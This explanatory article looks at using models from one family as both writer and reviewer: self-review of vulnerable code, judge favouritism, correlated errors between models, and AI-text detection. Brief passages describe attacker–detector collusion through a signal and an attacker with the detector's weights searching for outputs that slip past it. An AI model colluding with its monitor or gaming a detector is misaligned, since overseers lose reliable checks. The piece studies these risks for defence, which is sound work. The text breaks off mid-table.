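# When the same model family serves as both attacker and detector

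## What does it mean for one model family to be both attacker and detector?

Large language models learn from very large collections of text to continue a passage one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. They now write more essays, emails and software than people can read, so companies and researchers also use language models to approve code, grade answers or flag machine-written text. The model that checks the text often comes from the same developer as the model that wrote it, and sometimes they are the same model. This might make the check better or worse.

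Suppose a programmer asks a model for a C function that reads n whole numbers from a file and stores them in memory. The model writes a line that reserves n × 4 bytes, four for each number, which works for any ordinary n. But on a machine that holds sizes in 32 bits, a product above about 4.3 billion wraps around and starts again from zero. If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the line reserves only four bytes, enough for one number, and the function writes about a billion more past the end. Anyone who can choose n can therefore corrupt the program's memory. A second copy of the same model then receives the function in a new conversation and has to approve or reject it.

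Blain and Noiseux (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Broken by Default*. They gave 500 ordinary programming requests to each of seven models and checked the resulting 3,500 programs with a solver, which searches for an input that provably triggers a fault. Their analysis found at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of the programs, and all seven models produced the unguarded memory reservation. In a smaller test, on an earlier set of 50 requests, they returned 89 programs with proven flaws to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models caught 70 and missed 19 (21.3%). Mistral Large caught all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o caught 12 of 18.

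It is hard to say whether 21.3% is high, because each model was given only the programs it had written. A different model might have missed more or fewer.

### The roles

The attacker is the model that produces the harmful, deceptive or flawed output. In computer security the word implies intent, but here it also covers a model that merely errs. Nobody asked those seven models for unsafe code, but an intruder can exploit an accidental overflow as easily as a planted one, and the detector gets the same code either way. Intent still matters because a deliberate attacker can search for flaws that the detector tends to miss, so results measured on accidental flaws probably overstate how well the detector would catch sabotage.

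The detector is the model that must flag the output. It may be a judge that scores answers, a code reviewer, a critic in a debate or a simple classifier.

A model family is a set of models that share a base model (the network after its first and longest stage of training) or a developer's training pipeline. Usually these are the different sizes and successive versions of one product line. Brand names do not reliably identify a family. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek made several "distilled" versions of its R1 model by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. These versions carry DeepSeek's name but are built on another company's weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) ranked 33 candidate models by how closely their likely next words matched those of each distilled model, and the true Qwen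 or Llama base came first or second in all five cases.

### How closely two models can be related

| Relation of detector to attacker | What they share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | Weights, and the transcript of the work | A coding agent rates the patch it has just written |
| Same weights, new conversation | Weights | GPT-4o reviews a program from another GPT-4o session |
| Another size or version | Developer and much of the training | GPT-4 Turbo judges GPT-4o |
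| One trained on the other's outputs | Habits passed on through text | R1 reviews a Qwen model trained on R1's answers |
| Same developer only | Whatever data and methods the company reused | GPT-3.5 Turbo judges GPT-4o |
| Unrelated | No documented link | A Llama model reviews Qwen's code |

Studies of "self-review" or "same-family judging" may use any of the arrangements in these rows, and a result for one may not hold for another. The model is the same in the first two rows, but its verdicts differ. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Tests of a reviewer in fresh sessions may therefore not predict its verdicts when a developer deploys it inside the working session.

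The lower rows are ordered by documented origin, which need not match the order of effect sizes. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on text from a larger model and had large models judge the students. Their score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of two judges' win rates for that student. When the judge itself had written the training text, the score averaged 23.6%. When the writer was a model trained on the judge's outputs, it was 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts. It was 8.9% when the writer came from the judge's own product series, and 2.8% when it came from a different series by the same developer. In this experiment, then, the bias was larger when the writer had been trained on the judge's outputs than when it came from the same product series. The comparison rests on one pair of data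 generators (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and one kind of student, and it tests which answers judges prefer, not whether they detect harm.

Training data complicates the bottom row too. Wu, Zhao and Chen gave 32 models the same 250 prompts, took each model's 20 most likely next tokens, and measured the overlap between models after subtracting the overlap that unrelated prompts produce. Models with separate weights but identical training data scored 0.35. Fine-tuned models and their bases scored 0.33, related models from one developer 0.25 to 0.28, and pairs with no documented relationship still scored 0.17. The top two figures come from three pairs each, so their order means little. But a definition based on weights alone would treat the models with identical training data as unrelated. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses such a definition, counting two models as independent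 if they started from separate random weights, regardless of their training data.

How related two models are is a matter of degree, even when they come from different families. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that judge models gave higher scores to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, including models from other families.

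### Four effects of a shared origin

Sharing a family with the attacker might help the detector. If it recognizes patterns typical of that family's output, its miss rate should be lower on attacks from its own family than on attacks from other families.

However, using one family for both roles can also hurt detection, because the models may make correlated errors. If both learned that an unchecked multiplication in a memory allocation is safe, the detector will miss more of the flaws that the attacker tends to write. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers, concedes this risk. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of questions will both be wrong on 1% by chance, so only overlap above that rate is evidence of correlation. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models from the same company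 more often give the same wrong answer, though accurate models from different companies also make similar errors.

Favouritism means that the detector rates its own family's output more highly than it deserves. A detector that does this should flag less of that family's work, whether harmful or harmless. Collusion means that the attacker and detector act together to defeat the check, either by using a signal or because each can work out what the other will do. If they are colluding, the detector should catch the flaw once the signal is gone.

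If a copy of GPT-4o approves an overflow bug written by GPT-4o, the cause could be a shared blind spot, favouritism or collusion. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to put the same bug in code by other authors. A detector with a shared blind spot will pass the bug whoever wrote the code, including a human, whereas a detector that favours its own model's code will flag it in code from another author. Collusion is harder to isolate because a colluding detector also has to recognise its partner's work somehow.

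The four are also not fully separate in their causes. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. Text from the judge's own family was about twice as probable per token as text from other families, and adjusting for this predictability shrank the measured preference for the judge's own family by 61%. They treat that figure as a description, not as proof of cause. Still, it suggests that the familiarity that might help a model recognize its own family's text could also distort its judgment of that text's quality.

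### Misses, false alarms and rankings

Suppose a detector reads 100 harmful programs and 100 harmless ones and gives each a risk score, with these invented results:

| Risk score | Harmful programs | Harmless programs |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 5 |
| Medium | 25 | 15 |
| Low | 15 | 80 |

If the developer blocks only the "high" programs, 40 harmful ones get through and the detector stops 5 harmless ones. The miss rate is 40% and the false positive rate 5%. Blocking "medium" programs as well cuts the miss rate to 15% and raises the false positive rate to 20%. Neither number means much without the other, since a detector that flags everything misses nothing. (Blain and Noiseux's review test had no harmless programs in it, so a model that cried wolf at every function would have scored 89 out of 89.)

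AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the detector's threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The detector in the table has an AUROC of about 0.86.

Because AUROC does not depend on the threshold, it can hide favouritism. If a detector lowered the score of every program from its own family by the same amount, harmful or harmless, the ranking within that family and the AUROC would not change, but more of the harmful programs would pass at a fixed threshold. A fall in AUROC shows that the leniency is uneven. In one of Khullar and colleagues' coding tests, AUROC was 0.99 when a model rated its patches in a new context and 0.89 to 0.92 when it rated them in the conversation where it had written them, because its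 ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones.

Many studies instead report F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are bad with the share of bad items that the detector flags. F1 is high only when both shares are high.

### What a fair test needs

In the review test above, GPT-4o missed a third of the flaws it had written, while Mistral Large missed none. Mistral Large may be the better reviewer, or it may write more obvious bugs. The difference could also come from reviewing code written by the same model family. Because each model reviewed a different set of programs, we can't tell these explanations apart from the figures.

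Using one detector for every model does not solve this problem. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), three models wrote nine scripts and Claude Code reviewed them all. This setup was realistic, since people who generate code with a model are likely to review it with one. But a difference in results between the three models could come from the scripts or from the reviewer's relation to the models that wrote them.

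Using only one attacker creates the reverse problem, because the result can depend on which detectors are compared. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work that, according to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and compared reviewers that had the same prompt. A fresh session of the same model reached an F1 of 28.6%. GPT-5.4 scored higher, at 32.1%, and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower, at 27.0%, but neither differed significantly from the same-model review.

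The remedy is a crossed design, in which several attackers meet several detectors and every detector checks every attacker's output. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, built such a grid for the task of telling machine text from human text. Fifteen models each wrote 1,000 texts, and each then tried to sort all 15,000 from 1,000 human ones, which makes 225 pairings. Two cells show what the grid is for:

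- GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct scored an F1 of 3.0% on its own texts. Alone, that looks like a model blind to its own writing, and *Detecting the Machine* (2026) draws a conclusion of that kind from the results of one detector, Mistral-7B. But GPT-3.5 scored no higher than 15.2% on anybody's texts. It is simply a weak detector.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93.9% on its own texts, which alone looks like a gift for self-recognition. On texts from the other models of its generation it averaged about 99%. Its own were the ones it did worst on.

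Even with a full grid, it is possible to make the wrong comparison. Awuni and colleagues had four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge each other's answers in pairs, 9,312 judgments in all, scoring a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Holding the answers fixed and changing the judge shows the same bias in Qwen and Yi. Qwen's answers averaged 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the other three judges. Yi's answers averaged 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the other three, so each family's own judge added 0.076. Comparing the scores that one judge gave to different families' answers makes Qwen look much more biased than Yi. The Qwen judge scored its own family's answers 0.160 higher than the others' (0.620 against 0.460), while the Yi judge scored the two groups almost equally (0.497 against 0.501). This comparison is misleading because Qwen's answers were the strongest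 in the panel and Yi's were the weakest.

The algebra is short. Write the support that judge $j$ gives candidate $c$ as

$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_j$ the judge's general generosity, $b_c$ the candidate's quality, and $\gamma_{jc}$ whatever is peculiar to the pair. Kinship lives in $\gamma$. Comparing one judge's scores for different candidates leaves $b_c$ in the answer; comparing different judges on one candidate removes it. The generosity term drops out here only because every comparison hands out exactly one point, so no judge can be generous to all. Detectors face no such limit, and some flag more of everything. A detection study therefore has to subtract the detector's overall strictness as well as the difficulty of the attacker's output.

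*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) ran into both problems. The judge Kimi K2.6 showed the largest apparent preference for its own selections, but nearly every judge ranked those selections among the best. Two undiscriminating judges had also inflated the ratings. After accounting for both problems, there was no significant self-preference.

A grid also has to keep the setting constant. Song's same-conversation reviewer had seen the original request and the fresh-session reviewer had not, so a difference between them could come from the conversation or from the request. A grid also tests only the relationships between models that its builders include. Yuan and colleagues compared a model's own texts with those of other models, in new conversations. Awuni and colleagues never let a judge score its own answers, only those of its family.

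## Do related models miss the same things?

A reviewer that misses a fifth of all flaws is still useful if it catches most of the ones the writer overlooked. That depends on how many of the same flaws both models miss.

Let $a$ be the share of flawed items that one check misses and $b$ the share that a second check misses. For each item, let $X$ be 1 if the first check misses it and 0 otherwise, and define $Y$ the same way for the second. The product $XY$ is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation $r$ times the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability $a$ and 0 otherwise has standard deviation $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$, so

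$P(\text{both miss}) = ab + r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$

Suppose each check misses 20% of flawed items. If their misses are uncorrelated ($r = 0$), 4% of flawed items get past both. If $r = 0.5$, the correlation adds 0.5 × 0.16, or 8 points, so 12% get past both. Out of 100 flawed items, the first check misses 20, and the second catches 16 of those when $r = 0$ but only 8 when $r = 0.5$. When one model reviews another's code, the first check is the writing model's own ability to avoid the flaw.

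*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula and adds its limits. The joint miss rate cannot exceed the lower of the two miss rates or fall below $a + b - 1$. If the checks miss 10% and 5%, independent errors give a joint rate of 0.5%, while complete overlap gives 5%, which is ten times higher.

Accuracy also matters. Replacing the second check in the 12% case with one that is less correlated ($r = 0.3$) but misses 40% of flaws raises the joint miss rate to about 14%. So sharing a family hurts detection through this route only to the extent that it raises $r$, and switching families helps only if the new detector's own miss rate doesn't cancel the gain from lower correlation.

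### How often models give the same wrong answer

The largest study of overlapping errors is by Kim and colleagues, who used three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One covered 349 models on 12,032 questions from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the other covered 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. In the third dataset, 20 models scored how well résumés fitted job descriptions across 1,800 pairings. The researchers rated 450 of these pairings by hand and measured how strongly the models' deviations from the human ratings correlated with one another.

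On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% if wrong answers were random. On HELM, where questions had four options, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance.

Kim and colleagues then ran a regression to see which features of a model pair were associated with more agreement. The first row below gives the predicted agreement for two unrelated models of average accuracy. The middle rows show what each feature adds, and the last row combines three of the coefficients.

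| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, average accuracy | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | no data | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +0.050 | +0.136 | +0.086 |

On HELM, two unrelated models agree about 27 points more than chance, and a shared company adds only 2 points. On these figures, switching companies would avoid very few shared errors. Relatedness matters more in the Hugging Face data, where a shared company and architecture together add 14 points. That leaderboard includes many models that individuals made by fine-tuning somebody else's, so its related pairs may be more closely related than HELM's. Even there, unrelated pairs show about two-thirds as much excess agreement as related ones.

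Averages can obscure unusual pairs. Two Llama models, one of them a vision model based on a text-only version, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, as expected. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so 99.87% of the time, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them. Either the two models are related in a way nobody has documented, or the overlap has another cause. Either way, anyone who relied on company names to find an independent reviewer would have been misled.

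None of these percentages can go into the formula as $r$. They describe which wrong answer two models give once both have failed, whereas $r$ describes whether they fail on the same items. A detector that either flags an item or passes it has only one way to miss, so two detectors that both miss always "agree". The two quantities can also come apart. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. (A majority vote of all 15 still scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.)

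Kim and colleagues tested one case where agreement on wrong answers leads directly to missed errors. They used one model's answers as the answer key and graded the other models against it. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the model that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, because every shared mistake was marked correct.

### CAPA: measuring overlap with probabilities

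Goel and colleagues wanted a single score for how similar two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is a poor measure because accurate models often agree just by being right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. An older measure, error consistency, subtracts this chance level from the observed agreement and divides the result by the largest possible excess over chance. But it counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident each model was.

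Their replacement, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options of a multiple-choice question. The calculation has three steps.

1. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. This is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, $c_{obs}$.
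2. Find the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$. Imagine two independent models with those averages that spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. With $n$ options per question, their expected agreement is $c_{exp} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{n-1}$.
3. Compute $\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$. Zero means no more agreement than independent models of that accuracy would show. Positive values mean more similar mistakes.

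For example, suppose two models answer two questions with three options each, and A is always correct. On the first question, both models assign 0.8 to A and 0.1 to each of the others, so their agreement is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. On the second, both assign 0.2 to A, 0.7 to B and 0.1 to C, so their agreement is 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.54. Observed agreement is the average, 0.60. Each model assigns the correct option 0.5 on average, so expected agreement is 0.25 + 0.25/2 = 0.375, and CAPA is 0.225/0.625 = 0.36.

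Now let the second model prefer C to B on the second question, with 0.7 on C and 0.1 on B. Agreement on that question drops to 0.18, observed agreement to 0.42, and CAPA to 0.07. Error consistency would be 1 in both versions, since both models are right on the first question and wrong on the second. (The models in the first version are identical, and CAPA is still only 0.36. It reaches 1 only when both models are certain of the same answers.)

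To test whether similarity affects judging, Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. They computed CAPA from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judge models marked each open-ended answer right or wrong without seeing the correct one. Models more similar to a judge tended to receive higher scores from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, because good models resemble good judges. After controlling for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained significant for all nine.

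In one of their cases, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. This pattern would appear if the judge makes the same errors as the model it is grading, but also if it favours that model's style, and the experiment can't separate the two.

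They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same with a different measure, and in their HELM results the effect of accuracy is about six times that of company. Better detectors miss less, but the misses that remain seem to be increasingly shared across developers.

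### Forecasts by three unrelated models

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for shared errors outside multiple-choice tests. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left the average correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

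These numbers are far above the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters, but they overstate how similar the models' errors are, because both models' errors include the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters pick their probabilities at random, independently of each other and of events, with a variance of 0.05. If half the questions resolve yes, the outcome has a variance of 0.25, and their errors will correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05) = 0.83, which matches the highest figure in the study. The résumé results of Kim and colleagues have a milder version of this problem, since every model's deviation includes the same human rating.

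Spiro's better evidence is the direction of the errors. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which a shared outcome can't produce. So models from three developers share a bias here, though we can't tell from the correlations how much else they share.

### Newer models

Several studies from 2026 report $r$ itself, for models inside and outside the same family.

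Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models which of two responses was better. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models using probes, which are simple classifiers that judge from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images.

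The last column below is calculated by applying the formula to these correlations, assuming every check misses 20% of flaws. It shows how many more flaws per hundred two related checks would both miss, compared with two unrelated checks.

| Study | $r$, same family | $r$, different families | Extra joint misses per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.528 | 0.459 | 1.1 |
| Chen, harder benchmark | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.4 |
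| Kohli | 0.436 | 0.389 | 0.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.3 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 | 1.6 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 | 2.2 |

If the two models' errors were independent, both would miss the same case 4 times in a hundred. For unrelated models in these studies, that rate would be between 8 and 12.5 per hundred, and sharing a family would add at most about 2 more. Most of the overlap would therefore occur even if the models came from different families.

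Models from different families can be more alike in their errors than models from the same family. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, though the panel had only two same-family pairs for comparison. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen judge's errors were more similar to a Gemma judge's than to a smaller Qwen judge's.

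Gorbett and colleagues also counted joint misses directly. With one kind of probe, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another kind, the order reversed, to 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families, even though the correlation was again lower across families. This happened because two of the five families had only one model each, so those models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than the rest. Without them, the second comparison was a tie at 8.4%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

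Two strong models can have highly correlated errors and still be wrong together less often than two weak models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of the comparisons in Hossain and colleagues' main test, and their errors correlated at 0.56. Five small open models averaged 66%, and their errors correlated at only 0.20. By the formula, two of the strong judges would both be wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 16% for two of the weak ones. The correlation still removes much of the benefit of adding a second strong judge, since two with independent errors would both be wrong less than 1% of the time.

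Pairwise correlations are also a poor guide to how often a flaw will get past every check in a longer chain. Suppose three detectors read four flawed items. All three miss one item, and each also misses one item that the other two catch. Each detector then misses half the items and each pair misses one item in four together, as independence predicts, yet one item gets past all three. If instead a different pair misses each of three items and all three detectors catch the fourth, the pairwise figures are the same but nothing gets past all three. Chen found that real models are closer to the first case. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models in a larger pool failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, where the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Because 17 is a small number, the interval around the 5.2% is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

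These measurements don't directly test attackers against detectors. In nearly all of them, two models answer the same question or judge the same fixed text, and neither reviews what the other wrote. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model reviews the other's output. The studies also mostly compare different sizes or versions of related models, so they provide little evidence about models with identical weights. The closest case is a pair of Qwen judges that Hossain and colleagues trained in the same way from different random seeds. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. That is a larger family effect than most in the table, but the judges were weak and their verdicts noisy.

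### Why do the errors overlap?

Some of the overlap may come from wrong answer keys in the tests. Every model that knows the right answer to such a question is marked wrong, and better models make fewer real errors, so bad keys account for a larger share of their measured errors. If 3% of the keys are wrong and two judges that score 92% otherwise err independently, their measured correlation would be about 0.3. For two judges that score 66%, it would be below 0.02. Hossain and colleagues checked for label noise by flipping up to 10% of the labels, which barely changed the correlation, but they did this with their weak judges, where it should matter least. Bad keys could therefore explain part of the rise in correlation with accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) raises the same possibility for 46 graduate-level science questions, six of which all four tested models got wrong.

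Models may also share habits unrelated to a question's content, such as favoring option A. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the answer options for 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, beyond overall skill, followed the option letter rather than the question. That pattern depended on a single very small model, so it probably explains little about large ones.

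Measured difficulty explains little of the overlap in models' errors, even though hard questions are hard for everyone. In Kohli's main dataset, item difficulty, as shown by human disagreement, explained 7% to 14% of how far his panel's accuracy fell short of what independent judges would have achieved. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the small models found each item, the correlation between the strong judges stayed at 0.47. The other possible causes lie in how developers build the models.

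**Common web data.** Developers train models on much of the same public text, mistakes included. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that base models often repeat factual errors from their training data and that later training removes some of them, such as common misconceptions. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered yes-or-no questions about ten features of 300 writing systems, and all four were wrong on the same 172 items. Shared text could explain this overlap, though the count alone doesn't show the cause. Spiro offers weak evidence that the errors come from human writing. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters leaned the wrong way on the same topics as the models ($r = 0.87$), so the models may have learned the lean from people. But this correlation rests on five topics, and for later questions it was −0.28.

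Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, tried to measure how much pretraining contributes to the errors that models share. They had sixteen models rate the teaching in transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with how much each teacher's pupils later learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the variation in error, which they take as a sign that common pretraining accounts for much of the rest. That doesn't follow, because every model's error is calculated using the same noisy estimate of pupils' progress, and noise in that estimate would also look like an error that all the models share.

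**Similar post-training.** After pretraining, developers train models to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, often with similar methods and data. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with capability among instruction-tuned models, which suggests that this stage contributes. Hossain and colleagues tested this effect directly by training three small open models on preference data. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But the training lasted only 100 steps on about 200 examples, so the result is weak evidence about the far longer training of commercial models.

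Post-training could also strengthen preferences a model already had. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a base Llama model on about a thousand instructions, including a single metaphor that compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model still wrote about a river 48% of the time. One extra example strengthened a comparison the model already favoured, but the model adopted the sandwich comparison only after five to seven repetitions. This suggests that pretraining sets the preference and instruction tuning amplifies it. However, the experiment measured repetitiveness in one model's writing, and errors shared between models might arise differently.

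A student model trained on another model's outputs could pick up its teacher's mistakes along with its skills, which would link the errors of models from companies that share no weights. Of the possible links between models, this one has the least evidence. Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer partly to avoid this effect, but that doesn't exclude models trained on another company's outputs. The near-identical answers of text-unicorn and Palmyra would fit either such training or a shared underlying model. A proper test, which none of these studies ran, would train copies of one base model on the outputs of different teachers and check whether each student's errors move towards its own teacher's.

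Architecture looks like a minor cause of shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that using Mamba instead of the transformer, the design behind most language models, may not be enough to make a model's mistakes more distinctive.

Shared pretraining data seems the most likely main cause, because it would explain why unrelated models overlap in what they miss almost as much as related ones do. But this is an inference from the pattern of results, since no experiment here varied only the pretraining data.

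### An attacker with the detector's weights

The formula assumes that flawed items reach the detector regardless of what it tends to miss. An attacker who has the detector's weights can break that assumption by running a private copy, trying many versions of an attack and submitting one that passes. If the detector misses 20% of versions and its misses are independent, ten attempts give the attacker an 89% chance of finding at least one that passes. Access to the weights also lets the attacker see how each change affects the detector's score, which makes the search faster than random guessing.

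The advantage of having a private copy of the detector is separate from correlated errors. If the detector's weights are public, a model from any family could use this advantage, even if its natural mistakes had nothing in common with the detector's. A related model without access to the weights benefits only from the errors it shares with the detector. Keeping the weights private prevents an attacker from having a copy, but it doesn't stop both models from overlooking the same flaws.

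## Is a model better at detecting text written by its own family?

An attacker with a copy of the detector can search for outputs that the detector will miss. A copy of the attacker could similarly help the detector, which can use it to check how closely a text matches what the attacker tends to write. AI-text detection is the simplest test of this idea because the detector only has to decide whether a person or a model wrote a passage. A miss is a machine-written passage that the detector labels as human.

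Whether being from the same model family helps depends on how the detector works. Some detectors calculate how probable a text is under a particular language model, and these work best on that model's own text. Others ask a chatbot whether a machine wrote the text, and the effect of being from the same family then varies from model to model with no general pattern. Others are classifiers trained on labelled human and machine texts, and for these the choice of training texts seems to matter more than being from the same family.

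### How probable is the text?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the passage. The product is tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm. Models tend to write text that they assign a high probability, so early detectors flagged any passage with a high average log-probability. But people also write probable text, especially about routine subjects.

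Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, got around this by comparing each passage with slightly altered versions of itself. Their method hides two-word stretches at random until 15% of the words are gone, and a second model, T5, fills the gaps with plausible replacements. After up to 100 such rewrites, the detector subtracts their average log-probability from that of the original:

$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(\tilde{x}_i)$

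Here $x$ is the passage, $\tilde{x}_1$ to $\tilde{x}_k$ are the rewrites, and $p$ is the probability under the scoring model. With four rewrites each, two invented passages might come out like this:

| | Original | Rewrites | Average of rewrites | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine text | −200 | −212, −209, −215, −208 | −211 | 11 |
| Human text | −190 | −187, −194, −191, −188 | −190 | 0 |

The human passage is more probable than the machine passage, so a detector that used only raw probability would rank them in the wrong order. But every rewrite of the machine passage is less probable than the original, while rewrites of the human passage are sometimes more probable and sometimes less. Mitchell and colleagues also divide $d$ by the standard deviation of the rewrites' scores (about 3.2 for both passages here), which gives 3.5 for the machine passage and 0 for the human one. This step typically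 added about 0.02 to the AUROC.

The difference $d$ approximates how sharply the log-probability curves downward around the passage. In one dimension, let $f$ be the log-probability and $z$ a small random step with variance $\sigma^2$, equally likely in either direction. Then $f(x+z) \approx f(x) + f'(x)z + \frac{1}{2}f''(x)z^2$. The middle term averages to zero, so $f(x)$ minus the average of $f(x+z)$ is about $-\frac{1}{2}\sigma^2 f''(x)$, which is positive near a local maximum. A real passage can change in many directions, so the sum of the second derivatives in all of them replaces $f''$.

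DetectGPT reached an average AUROC of 0.97 on news stories written by five open models of the time, compared with 0.87 for the best earlier method. It did worse on some other material, and scored 0.79 on Wikipedia-style paragraphs written by GPT-NeoX, the largest of the five models at 20 billion parameters.

### Matching the scorer to the source

In those tests, the model that scored the text had also written it. The match matters because a model picks words according to its own probabilities, so its text tends to sit near a peak of those probabilities. Another model's peaks will be elsewhere, so a rewrite that lowers the text's probability under the source model may raise it under a different scoring model. Mitchell and colleagues tried all nine pairings of three models and found that detection was best when the same model wrote and scored the text.

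*Applying Ensemble Methods to Model-Agnostic Machine-Generated Text Detection* (Ong and Quek, 2024) has a fuller grid. Three small models continued news articles, and five models scored the results with DetectGPT. Two of the sources, GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2 Medium, belong to one family. GPT-Neo comes from a different developer, and BERT and RoBERTa fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it. Each cell gives the AUROC on German articles, then on English ones.

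| Source | GPT-Neo scores | GPT-2 scores | GPT-2 Medium scores | BERT scores | RoBERTa scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.78 / 0.25 | 0.37 / 0.63 | 0.47 / 0.84 |
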